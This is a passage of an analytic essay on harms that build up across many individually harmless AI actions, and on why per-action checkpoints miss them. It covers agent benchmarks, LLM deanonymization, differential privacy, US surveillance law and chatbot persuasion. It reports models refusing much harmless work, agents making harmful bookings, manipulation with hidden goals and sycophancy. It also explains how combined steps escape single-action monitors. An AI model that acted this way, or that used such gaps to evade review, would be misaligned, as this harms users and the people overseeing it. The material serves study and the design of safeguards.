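If Kagan is right, a checkpoint could count each action's expected share of the total harm against it. Suppose emergency grants at the benefits office are $3,000 each, as much as 20 of the agent's $150 orders. Cancelling one order usually wouldn't free enough money for another grant, but there is about a 1 in 20 chance that it would. Over the year, 7,500 orders use up the money for 375 grants, or one-twentieth of a grant per order. A checkpoint could weigh the usefulness of another box of envelopes against one-twentieth of a family's emergency grant,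 and it would refuse most of the orders. Even a check with no memory of earlier orders could therefore limit the accumulated harm, if it had the right figure for each order's share.

Somebody still has to work out the price, which requires an *aggregate measure*, a measurement of totals, rates or outcomes over many actions, users or months. The office has to estimate how many orders the agent will place, how much they will cost and what the money would otherwise have paid for, and update the price when any of these changes.

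The checkpoint must also count each action's share of the harm, however small. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If each component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a hundred reactors with a thousand components each would run that risk a million times in ten days. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. A checkpoint that escalates only actions above some level of risk fails in the same way when enough actions fall below that level.

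Expected shares work best for sums and thresholds. With feedback, an early step's share should also include the harm it adds by enlarging later steps. The agent's first 2% increase adds only $20 to that week's order, but it raises every order after it and costs the office about $1,800 over the year. A reviewer would need a forecast to work that out. In a combination, there is no natural way to divide the harm, since removing either part prevents all of it. Assigning half the harm to the hot tub would penalise every customer who can use one safely.

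If Nefsky is right about some harms, no share of those harms can be assigned to a single step, and only the total can be judged. The office would then have to rely on a spending cap, much as banking rules count related payments together. Her question about why a particular torturer counts as part of the group matters for blame, but the office can set a cap without answering it. Kagan's and Nefsky's positions therefore lead to different checkpoints, but both require someone to measure the total.

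### What happened when agents had to combine facts

The best direct evidence on AI agents concerns combinations. *SEAM* sets out 150 rules like the one about Mei and the hot tub, covering medicines, allergies, vulnerable people, consent and other everyday hazards, and builds 600 scenarios from them. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to take care of a colleague's latest email. The agent reads the request, opens a booking site, fills in a form, confirms and replies. No page contains both the fact about the person and the fact about the thing to book, or points out the conflict. The site always offers a safe alternative.

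Each scenario comes in five versions. In one, the agent has to work out the danger from the screens. A harmless version changes a single fact, so that the tub is at 32 °C and the same clicks are safe. The other three state the danger in one sentence, in the user's instruction, in the colleague's email or as a quotation that the user passes on. The harmless versions show whether an agent avoids harm only by refusing every booking, which would make it useless.

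The researchers tested 11 models in 17 configurations and scored them using the booking site's log. The results below leave out two specialised computer-use models, which did badly even when the user stated the danger.

| Model and setting | Harmful bookings, danger only on screens | Harmful bookings, danger stated by the user | Harmless twins completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models (range over ten configurations) | 17.5–91.6% | 1.1–22.0% | 91.8–99.6% |
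| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

The models in the first row identified the bookings as dangerous when given the facts together, but usually failed to act on the same facts when they appeared on separate screens. The Claude and GPT models almost never made a harmful booking, but some left much of the harmless work undone. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort mostly ran out of steps, so its low rate of harm is not evidence of good judgement.

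A reviewer who had all the facts would probably have caught the harm at the final, irreversible click. Two human annotators judged a sample of 36 rules. Neither would have carried out any of the harmful requests, and they would have completed 71 of 72 harmless ones. When they saw one page at a time, they flagged only 2 of 144 pages from harmful tasks.

Models also did well as reviewers when they had all the relevant pages and time to reason. They recommended stopping 90–97% of the harmful bookings and 9–15% of the harmless twins. But when the same models did the tasks as agents, they made 18–51% of the harmful bookings, and in 81–89% of those cases they had recommended stopping when asked separately. A separate checkpoint that enforced those verdicts would have prevented most of this harm.

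When the model is asked matters much less than what information is in front of it. In another test, the researchers paused a DeepSeek model on the final review page and asked whether the booking should go ahead. The model recommended stopping in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the booking site's own record, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. A checkpoint that shows a reviewer only the last screen and an approval button would have the same weakness.

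The "full context" condition is also hard to meet. In some scenarios, the crucial fact was in a separate email that the agent's task gave it no reason to open. One DeepSeek model opened that email in at most 6% of runs and made the harmful booking in more than 90%. A reviewer who saw only what the agent had seen would also have missed the danger.

False alarms are another problem. In a test that pairs each harmful task with a harmless twin, half the tasks are dangerous, but most real bookings are safe. If one booking in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer with the models' error rates would probably stop it, along with 90 to 150 of the safe ones.

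*SEAM* therefore supports better-informed checkpoints, at least for combinations that end in a decisive click. It doesn't test sums, thresholds or feedback.

People can also create combinations deliberately, by dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

### Harm from ordinary instructions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that arises even when the user has no bad intent. They define unintended behaviour to include both single harmful actions and "sequences of benign-looking steps that collectively result in unsafe outcomes". They started with ordinary computer tasks and had a language model propose a plausible harm and a small change to the instruction that would make that harm more likely. An agent then attempted the task, and the system used the result to revise the instruction while keeping it realistic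 and harmless.

This method produced harmful behaviour in Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, for up to 72.5% of the altered starting instructions in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks using several applications. Many of the successful instructions also worked on other models. These rates measure how often a determined search finds a failure, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in everyday use.

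They also provide little evidence about accumulation, because they count single harmful actions too. In the paper's leading example, a user asks for an account with restricted access, and the agent changes the remote login settings for the entire machine, making the machine easier to attack. A per-action checkpoint could have refused this change because it was a single, identifiable action.

Jones and colleagues also exclude ordinary mistakes. They count a behaviour only if the agent's written reasoning shows coordinated effort towards a harmful outcome. That makes sense for a study of agents that misread what users want, but it rules out the clearest cases of accumulated harm. The agent that ordered 7,500 boxes of envelopes never planned any harm, so its year of purchases wouldn't count.

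## Gathering information that is harmless piece by piece

Ordering envelopes spends money, so a running total can reveal excessive orders. But reading a record or searching the web doesn't change the record or the website, so there is little reason for a checkpoint to block it. It therefore makes sense that GitLab and Anthropic let agents read files without approval by default. An agent may open hundreds of files to fix one bug, and a person who had to approve each one would soon approve requests without reading them.

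But reading changes what the reader knows, and nobody can undo that. In the benefits office, three routine lookups revealed that a resident had moved into a refuge. The address record might show a sudden move, which people make for many reasons. The school transfer narrows down the district, and the travel claim points to an appointment that only a few organisations there offer. Each fact alone fits hundreds of residents and many innocent explanations, but the three together leave only one plausible explanation.

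The same process of elimination can also identify the person in an anonymous record. In that case, we can estimate how many facts it takes.

### How many facts single out one person

A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. About 340 million people live in the United States, and log₂(340,000,000) is about 28.3, so facts worth a little over 28 bits are enough to single out one of them. Three facts that appear on many ordinary forms supply more than that, if people are spread evenly over the possible values:

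| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth | 365 days × 80 years = 29,200 | 14.8 |
| Postcode (ZIP code area) | about 33,000 | 15.0 |
| All three | about 1.9 billion | 30.8 |

With 1.9 billion combinations for 340 million people, most people would have a combination to themselves.

People are not spread evenly. A postcode with 50,000 residents has only 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date, so more than half of its residents share theirs with someone else in the postcode. Adding the bits from each fact also overstates the total when the facts overlap. If the postcode is already known, a child's school adds little information about where the family lives, because most children go to school nearby.

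Unusual facts do more to identify a person. A fact true of one person in a thousand provides about ten bits of information, so three unrelated facts of that kind are usually enough to pick out one American. For example, someone might be identifiable as a person who keeps bees, studied in a particular small town and repairs church organs. People mention such facts freely because none of them is a secret.

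*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes two results that made this danger well known. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues later showed that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Both results relied on structured data. Forum posts are unstructured, so until recently somebody had to read them to work out who wrote them. This took hours per person, which protected almost everyone who wasn't worth the effort.

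### What language models change

Lermen and colleagues tested whether that protection still holds. For one experiment they found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised what each user had posted, and the researchers removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

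It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly, and gave up on nearly all the others. Its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was therefore 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the open web with a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles to compare methods fairly. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, and measured its *recall*, the share of true matches it found. Recall was 45.1%, against 0.1% for an adaptation of the older technique that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates. Without that step, recall was 4.4%.

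These figures probably overstate the danger to an average user. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts to their real names may never have cared much about anonymity, so their posts are likely easier to trace. In the matching experiment, every account had a true match in the collection, which a real searcher couldn't count on. On a harder task, linking accounts across Reddit's film communities, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%.

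One test used deliberately anonymized text from people whose names the researchers did not know in advance. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of these interviews and judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists, with two errors. They had to check the matches by hand, so the true rate is uncertain.

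Lermen and colleagues attribute the change mainly to cost. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but not for $4.

The individual steps a checkpoint can inspect in such a search are web queries and page views, much like those of an agent checking a reference or looking for a plumber. But an instruction such as "find out who wrote these posts" can give a check a reason to refuse, and in the interview test the agent refused or abstained in 22 of 33 cases. However, journalists, fraud investigators and people looking for lost relatives give similar instructions for good reasons. The caseworker in the benefits office asked only for help preparing a meeting, so even the instruction was harmless.

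### Measuring disclosure as it adds up

A history-based check needs an amount to add up, such as a price, and lookups don't have one. Counting bits doesn't quite solve this, because the number of bits a fact supplies depends on what the observer already knows. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed *differential privacy*, a measure whose guarantee holds whatever the observer knows. It limits how much any one person's record can affect a system's answers.

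Suppose the office's agent refuses to discuss individuals and answers only with counts. A colleague asks how many claimants live in the refuge, and the agent answers 12. The colleague then asks how many of them were not born on 4 March 1991, and the agent answers 11. Neither question names anyone, and a reviewer could reasonably approve both, but the two answers together reveal that a claimant born on that day lives in the refuge.

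Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A randomised system M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of answers S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including a person's record can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without it. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the resident was in the refuge could become at most 52.5% sure after one answer. For a count, the system can stay within this limit by adding noise with an average size of 10, so a true count of 12 might be reported as 5 or 20.

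The guarantee weakens with every answer, and the definition shows by how much. Two answers can shift the odds by at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so k answers at ε each cost at most kε in total. For ε = 0.1 and k = 100:

100 × 0.1 = 10, and e^10 ≈ 22,000

The observer's 50% could now rise to 99.995%. Each of the hundred answers is as safe on its own as the first, but together they guarantee almost no protection. For example, if the observer asks the same question a hundred times and the system adds fresh noise to each answer, averaging the answers shrinks the error from about 10 to about 1.

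The figure of 10 assumes that every answer leaks as much as possible and in the same direction. Usually some of the noise misleads the observer and partly cancels what other answers reveal. If the system's designers accept a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, they can use a tighter bound on the total:

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ set at one in a million, this gives 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8) + 10 × 0.105, or about 5.26 + 1.05 = 6.31. The odds can then shift by a factor of about 550 instead of 22,000, which still allows the observer to go from 50% to 99.8% confidence. The figure is lower because the square root makes the larger term grow more slowly than the number of answers. For fewer than about 35 answers at these settings, the simple sum gives the lower figure.

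The office could therefore limit the total ε to 1 and count each answer as 0.1. A monitor would then allow ten questions and refuse the eleventh, as it would with a spending cap. The monitor's log can't establish that 0.1 is the right figure for an answer, though, because the definition compares what the system did with what it would have done on a different database, as the hyperproperties in the earlier section do. The designers have to prove the figure from the way the system generates its noise.

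Differential privacy suits statistics better than it suits an agent's usual work. A caseworker who needs to send a letter can't use an address with random noise added, and no finite ε allows releasing the exact one. The composition rule holds across separate databases, but someone has to track the total. If the housing office and the school board each use a privacy budget of 1 on the same family, the family's exposure may be 2, and neither office's monitor would detect that total.

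The guarantee also doesn't cover inferences about a person from a general pattern. Suppose a study with enough noise to meet the guarantee shows that travel claims to a certain street nearly always come from people in refuges. Anyone who sees such a claim can infer that the claimant is probably in a refuge, even if the claimant's record wasn't in the study.

### How American courts have treated combined records

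US courts have also had to choose between judging each piece of information and judging the whole collection. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search in a criminal investigation. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that officers who used a radio beeper to help them follow a car had not conducted a search, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. The *mosaic theory* holds that a collection of observations can amount to a search even if no single observation does. Under this theory, watching a thousand journeys could be a search, though it would seem not to be one if courts judged each journey separately.

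The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) recounts how the justices moved in this direction. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five of them agreed that tracking a car by GPS for a long period intruded on privacy. Following someone for weeks had once been so expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody would compile a record of all their movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this reasoning to phone companies' records of which masts a phone connects to. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's records without a warrant, and the Court held that accessing seven days of them was a search. It did not decide whether accessing records for a shorter period would also be a search.

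*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, answered that question. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of records were too few to reveal much about anyone's life.

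Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, five of them for the reasons Justice Kagan gave. Kagan wrote that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion has gone far enough. A limit of a few hours gives little protection when officials can choose those hours afterwards from a complete record.

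In a footnote to her opinion, Kagan describes the problem with a time limit. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30? Would state and federal investigators each get six hours? A designer who resets an agent's monitor every morning, or gives each agent its own monitor, has to answer much the same questions.

*Chatrie* therefore gives people some protection against a mosaic without requiring anyone to measure it. Under *Carpenter*, somebody had to know how many days of data the police had already collected. Now each request for phone location records counts as a search, however short the period, so a check with no memory of earlier requests can apply the rule. Like other rules stricter than the harm requires, it also burdens harmless requests. Justice Alito objected in dissent that police would need a warrant however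 brief or innocuous their request. He would have kept the distinction between brief and long tracking, and he noted that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location feature. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but thought its reasoning weak, since an officer could have followed Chatrie for the same two hours without a warrant. He preferred to treat the location record as Chatrie's property.

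The Court did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling will not help Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant. It is also unclear how far the Court's reasoning extends to other large databases, such as records of search engine queries.

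The approach depends on a recognisable category of sensitive records, such as location histories. But an address record, a school transfer and a travel claim have nothing in common that would have led a legislator or judge to put them under the same rule.

### Records the government buys

In *Chatrie*, police compelled a company to hand over data. Agencies can also buy data from commercial brokers, who collect it from phone apps and other sources. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies maintain that *Carpenter*'s warrant requirement applies only when they compel disclosure. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, argues that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get.

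The known purchases are large. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by 100 billion records a day. Under a 2024 policy, intelligence agencies should take extra care with sensitive data they buy, but each agency decides what counts as sensitive. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to prohibit many of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

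In 2026 these purchases became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had been using. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

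According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed because the law and the department's policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also objected to a supplier having a say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

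Anthropic's chief executive replied that the law permits too much. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He objected to what the contract would allow in future, and said that, to the company's knowledge, the two restrictions had not hindered the military's use of its models.

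Both sides could be right about the law, because they disagree about what counts as surveillance. If buying records doesn't count, as the Pentagon maintains, then the law can ban mass surveillance and still let an agency analyse purchased records on millions of people. Just Security argues that the definition should depend on the outcome, since the government gets the same information whether it buys the records from a company or compels the company to hand them over. That is a persuasive account of the harm, but it doesn't settle who should set the definition, and the Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected officials and their appointees should.

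On 27 February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a separate statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Both rulings concern the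 government's treatment of a supplier, and neither settles whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased records on Americans.

The disputed restriction would have been hard to enforce anyway. The California court found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The version of Claude for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system that produces them can't block anything. According to Stanciuc, the Washington court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But such refusals apply to one request at a time, and a request to summarize one purchased record looks like ordinary intelligence work, which Anthropic's terms allowed.

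### From knowledge to harm

Information about where someone lives, prays or spends the night usually does them no harm until somebody acts on it. A reviewer may therefore still be able to check that later action. How much this helps depends on who takes the action and what the reviewer can find out about it.

Blackmail offers the clearest opportunity for a check on single actions, because it requires a threat, which is a single message with a recognisable purpose. A checkpoint on an agent's outgoing messages could stop it. But if the agent only uncovers a secret, such as an affair or a debt, and a person writes and sends the threat, the message never passes through the checkpoint.

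Gathering information to prepare an attack raises a similar problem. If an AI agent is to carry out the attack on a computer network, it will eventually issue commands that a checkpoint can refuse. But if the target is a person or a building, the last step any AI system takes may be looking up a timetable. Guards and police must then prevent the harm, and they won't have seen the searches.

Political repression is harder to stop at a late stage because it works through many separate decisions about individuals. According to Just Security, the US Army used about 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War to monitor civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, trying to identify 100,000 anonymous accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000. Identifying an account takes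 less work than compiling a file, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the need for staff limits such programmes less than it once did.

The decisions that follow, such as refusing a visa, adding a name to a watchlist or making an arrest, are high-stakes actions for the people concerned. An official makes or approves many of them and could in principle refuse, but may see only a name and a risk score. To judge the case well, the official would have to know which records produced the score and whether the government should have combined them at all. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a warning more than for acting on a false one. False warnings would be common. If the agent in the Hacker News experiment made errors at the same rate on 100,000 accounts, it would attach the wrong person's name to about 7,400 of them.

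Some of the harm occurs even if no one later decides to use the information. People who believe the government keeps files on protesters may stay at home or stop writing. The ACLU and CDT list this chilling of speech among the dangers of applying AI to bulk data. A reviewer has no further action to refuse, because the harm consists of things people decide not to do.

An earlier action may be easier to stop. Before anyone can search a broker's database, an official has to sign a contract that names the seller, states the price and describes the data. Signing it is a single action, which a reviewer could recognise as dangerous without predicting any of the later searches. The bill that the House passed in 2024 would have created a legal barrier to such contracts. It would not have affected the open web, where Lermen and colleagues' agent found its answers by reading pages that anyone could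 visit.

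## Persuasion and influence over many conversations

A chatbot can influence people even without a profile pieced together from their scattered data. Any reply may slightly change what the reader believes or does. A checkpoint could block a reply that contains a threat or an obvious lie, but most influential replies contain neither. If their effects last, they add up in the reader's mind, and no log records them.

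*Persuasion is* any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the listener to weigh, from *manipulation*, which bypasses the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when the agreement isn't warranted. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't need a position to argue for, because it reinforces whatever opinion the user brings. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to training on user feedback, since people tend to rate agreeable replies highly.

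A reviewer can look for signs of manipulation in a single reply, such as an appeal to fear. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such signs predict the effect on people. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, people discussed public policy, money or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. In some conversations, the model had instructions to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative techniques. In others, it had the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the number of manipulative techniques it used did not consistently predict how far people moved, so a monitor that counts them would be a poor guide to the harm.

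### How true replies can mislead

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly and a chatbot that tells only the truth. Suppose vaccines are safe, but the user wonders whether they are dangerous. In each round the chatbot receives two true headlines and passes on one. A headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous, so each headline the user reads shifts their odds that vaccines are safe by a factor of 1.5.

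An impartial chatbot picks a headline at random. It passes on a worrying one 40% of the time, and the user gradually learns the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever headline fits the opinion the user has just voiced. If the user has voiced a fear, the chatbot can supply a worrying headline unless both are reassuring:

1 − (3/5)² = 0.64

The user now gets worrying news 64% of the time, grows more afraid, and becomes more likely to voice the fear again. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the false belief will be more than 99% confident after seeing twelve more worrying headlines than reassuring ones.

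The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic and all of them were true, a significantly larger share of simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. Warning the users that the chatbot might be sycophantic lowered that share, but it stayed above the impartial baseline when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic.

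A reviewer who saw only one of these replies would find a true and relevant headline. The fault is in how the chatbot selected it, which depends on what the chatbot would have told a user with the opposite opinion. A ban on such selection, like the rule about the refuge in the benefits office, therefore concerns conversations that never took place. A tester could roughly enforce it by asking the same question as a worried user and as a confident one, then comparing the answers.

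Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In one, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe he was living in a false universe, took more ketamine and cut off his family. Transcripts show he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him but continued anyway.

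Unlike most real people, though, the simulated users hear only from the chatbot. In Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues' *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people had spoken conversations with a language model about feminism. Sycophancy was nearly universal, but it was associated only with how people experienced the conversation, not with changes in their opinions. One conversation about a familiar controversy is a weak test of a process that takes a hundred rounds, but the result is still a reason not to assume that flattery always changes minds.

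### Many people or a few powerful ones

Slightly shifting the views of a great many people can cause serious harm. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. According to PsyPost, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a six-minute conversation with a chatbot before the 2024 US election moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

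A model can shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. Frantzi and colleagues told one version of their model to argue for feminism, one to argue against it, and one to take no side. The version that took no side also moved opinions in favour of feminism. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a hypothetical company that makes its assistant slightly more soothing in political conversations. The change might reduce anger about policing or inequality across a whole population without a single objectionable reply, and outsiders would have few ways to notice.

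The other route is steady influence on a few people whose decisions affect many others, such as a minister, a general or the head of a bank. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that even members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. A chatbot that changed one minister's view of a war or a budget could do more damage than one that slightly shifted the views of a million voters.

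Statistics can reveal a chatbot's effect across many people, but not its effect on a single person. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinions by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. An experiment would need about 2,450 people who use the chatbot and 2,450 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. A company with millions of users could easily run that experiment. But there is no such comparison for a country's only finance minister. If she changes her mind after reading a chatbot's summary, she may look exactly like a minister who has responded to the evidence.

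### The effect of one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurements of persuasion in a single conversation, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

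The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
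| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from speed and length. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

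The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their conversation partner had made things up. Checking each reply for accuracy would therefore help, and a per-action checkpoint could do that. But a conversation with 37 accurate claims for one side would pass the check and could still be highly persuasive.

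In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same proposals again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

A shift of 1.9 points may not matter much if people have one such conversation in a lifetime, but many people use a chatbot every day. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) suggests that small changes build up over many exchanges into effects that studies of single messages miss. A simple model shows how large they would become if they simply added up. Let e be the immediate effect of one conversation, and r the share of that effect that remains by the time of the next. The total shift just after the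 latest conversation then approaches:

e + er + er² + er³ + … = e/(1 − r)

The follow-up gives an estimate of r. After about ten months, 1.9/12.9, or 14.7%, of the effect remained. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, the monthly share is the tenth root of 0.147, or about 0.826. Someone who has one such conversation a month would eventually shift by:

12.9/(1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points

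This is implausible. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so a person who starts in the middle can move by at most 50 points. If monthly arguments worked this way, almost anyone with a persistent friend or a favourite newspaper would hold extreme views. At least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

The assumption that persuasion fades at a steady rate may be wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If r, the share that remains after each month, is about 0.4, the total effect of repeated conversations levels off between 20 and 22 points. But at that rate, the effect of one conversation would practically disappear in ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15% of it then. Opinions may drift back quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Sheen (2025), who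 used an older model to argue about kidney markets and free trade, also found some change remaining after 18 weeks. When the effect fades slowly, more of it remains for later conversations to add to.

In the model, the tenth conversation also persuades as much as the first, but the evidence on claims gives reason to doubt this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. If a second conversation with 37 new claims acted like an extension of the first, it would add about 2.6 points instead of 12.9. If it repeated the old claims, it might only restore the part of the first conversation's effect that had faded.

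The assumptions give very different predictions for someone who has one conversation a month:

| Assumption | Shift after 4 conversations (points) | Shift after 12 conversations (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects add up and 82.6% remains each month | 40 | 67 |
| Effects add up and fade quickly, then slowly | 25 | 43 |
| Effects add up and 40% remains each month | 21 | 21 |
| Each conversation only restores the original effect | 13 | 13 |

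The second row uses a power curve that passes through 40% after one month and 14.7% after ten.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve monthly conversations that argue for the same position. A control group would have the same number of conversations about something else, since answering the same survey every month may itself change people's answers. The researchers would measure opinions before and after each conversation, and again six months after the last. Another group would hear the opposing case between conversations, as people usually do in real life.

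Existing studies don't isolate the effect of repeated conversations with an AI. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with the same model about the same topic. But it had no control group that went without AI conversations, and participants estimated their own changes of opinion, so the data can't show how much repetition contributed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested one shopping session and leaves open whether further sessions would build trust or suspicion.

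### Suggestions that become the user's own words

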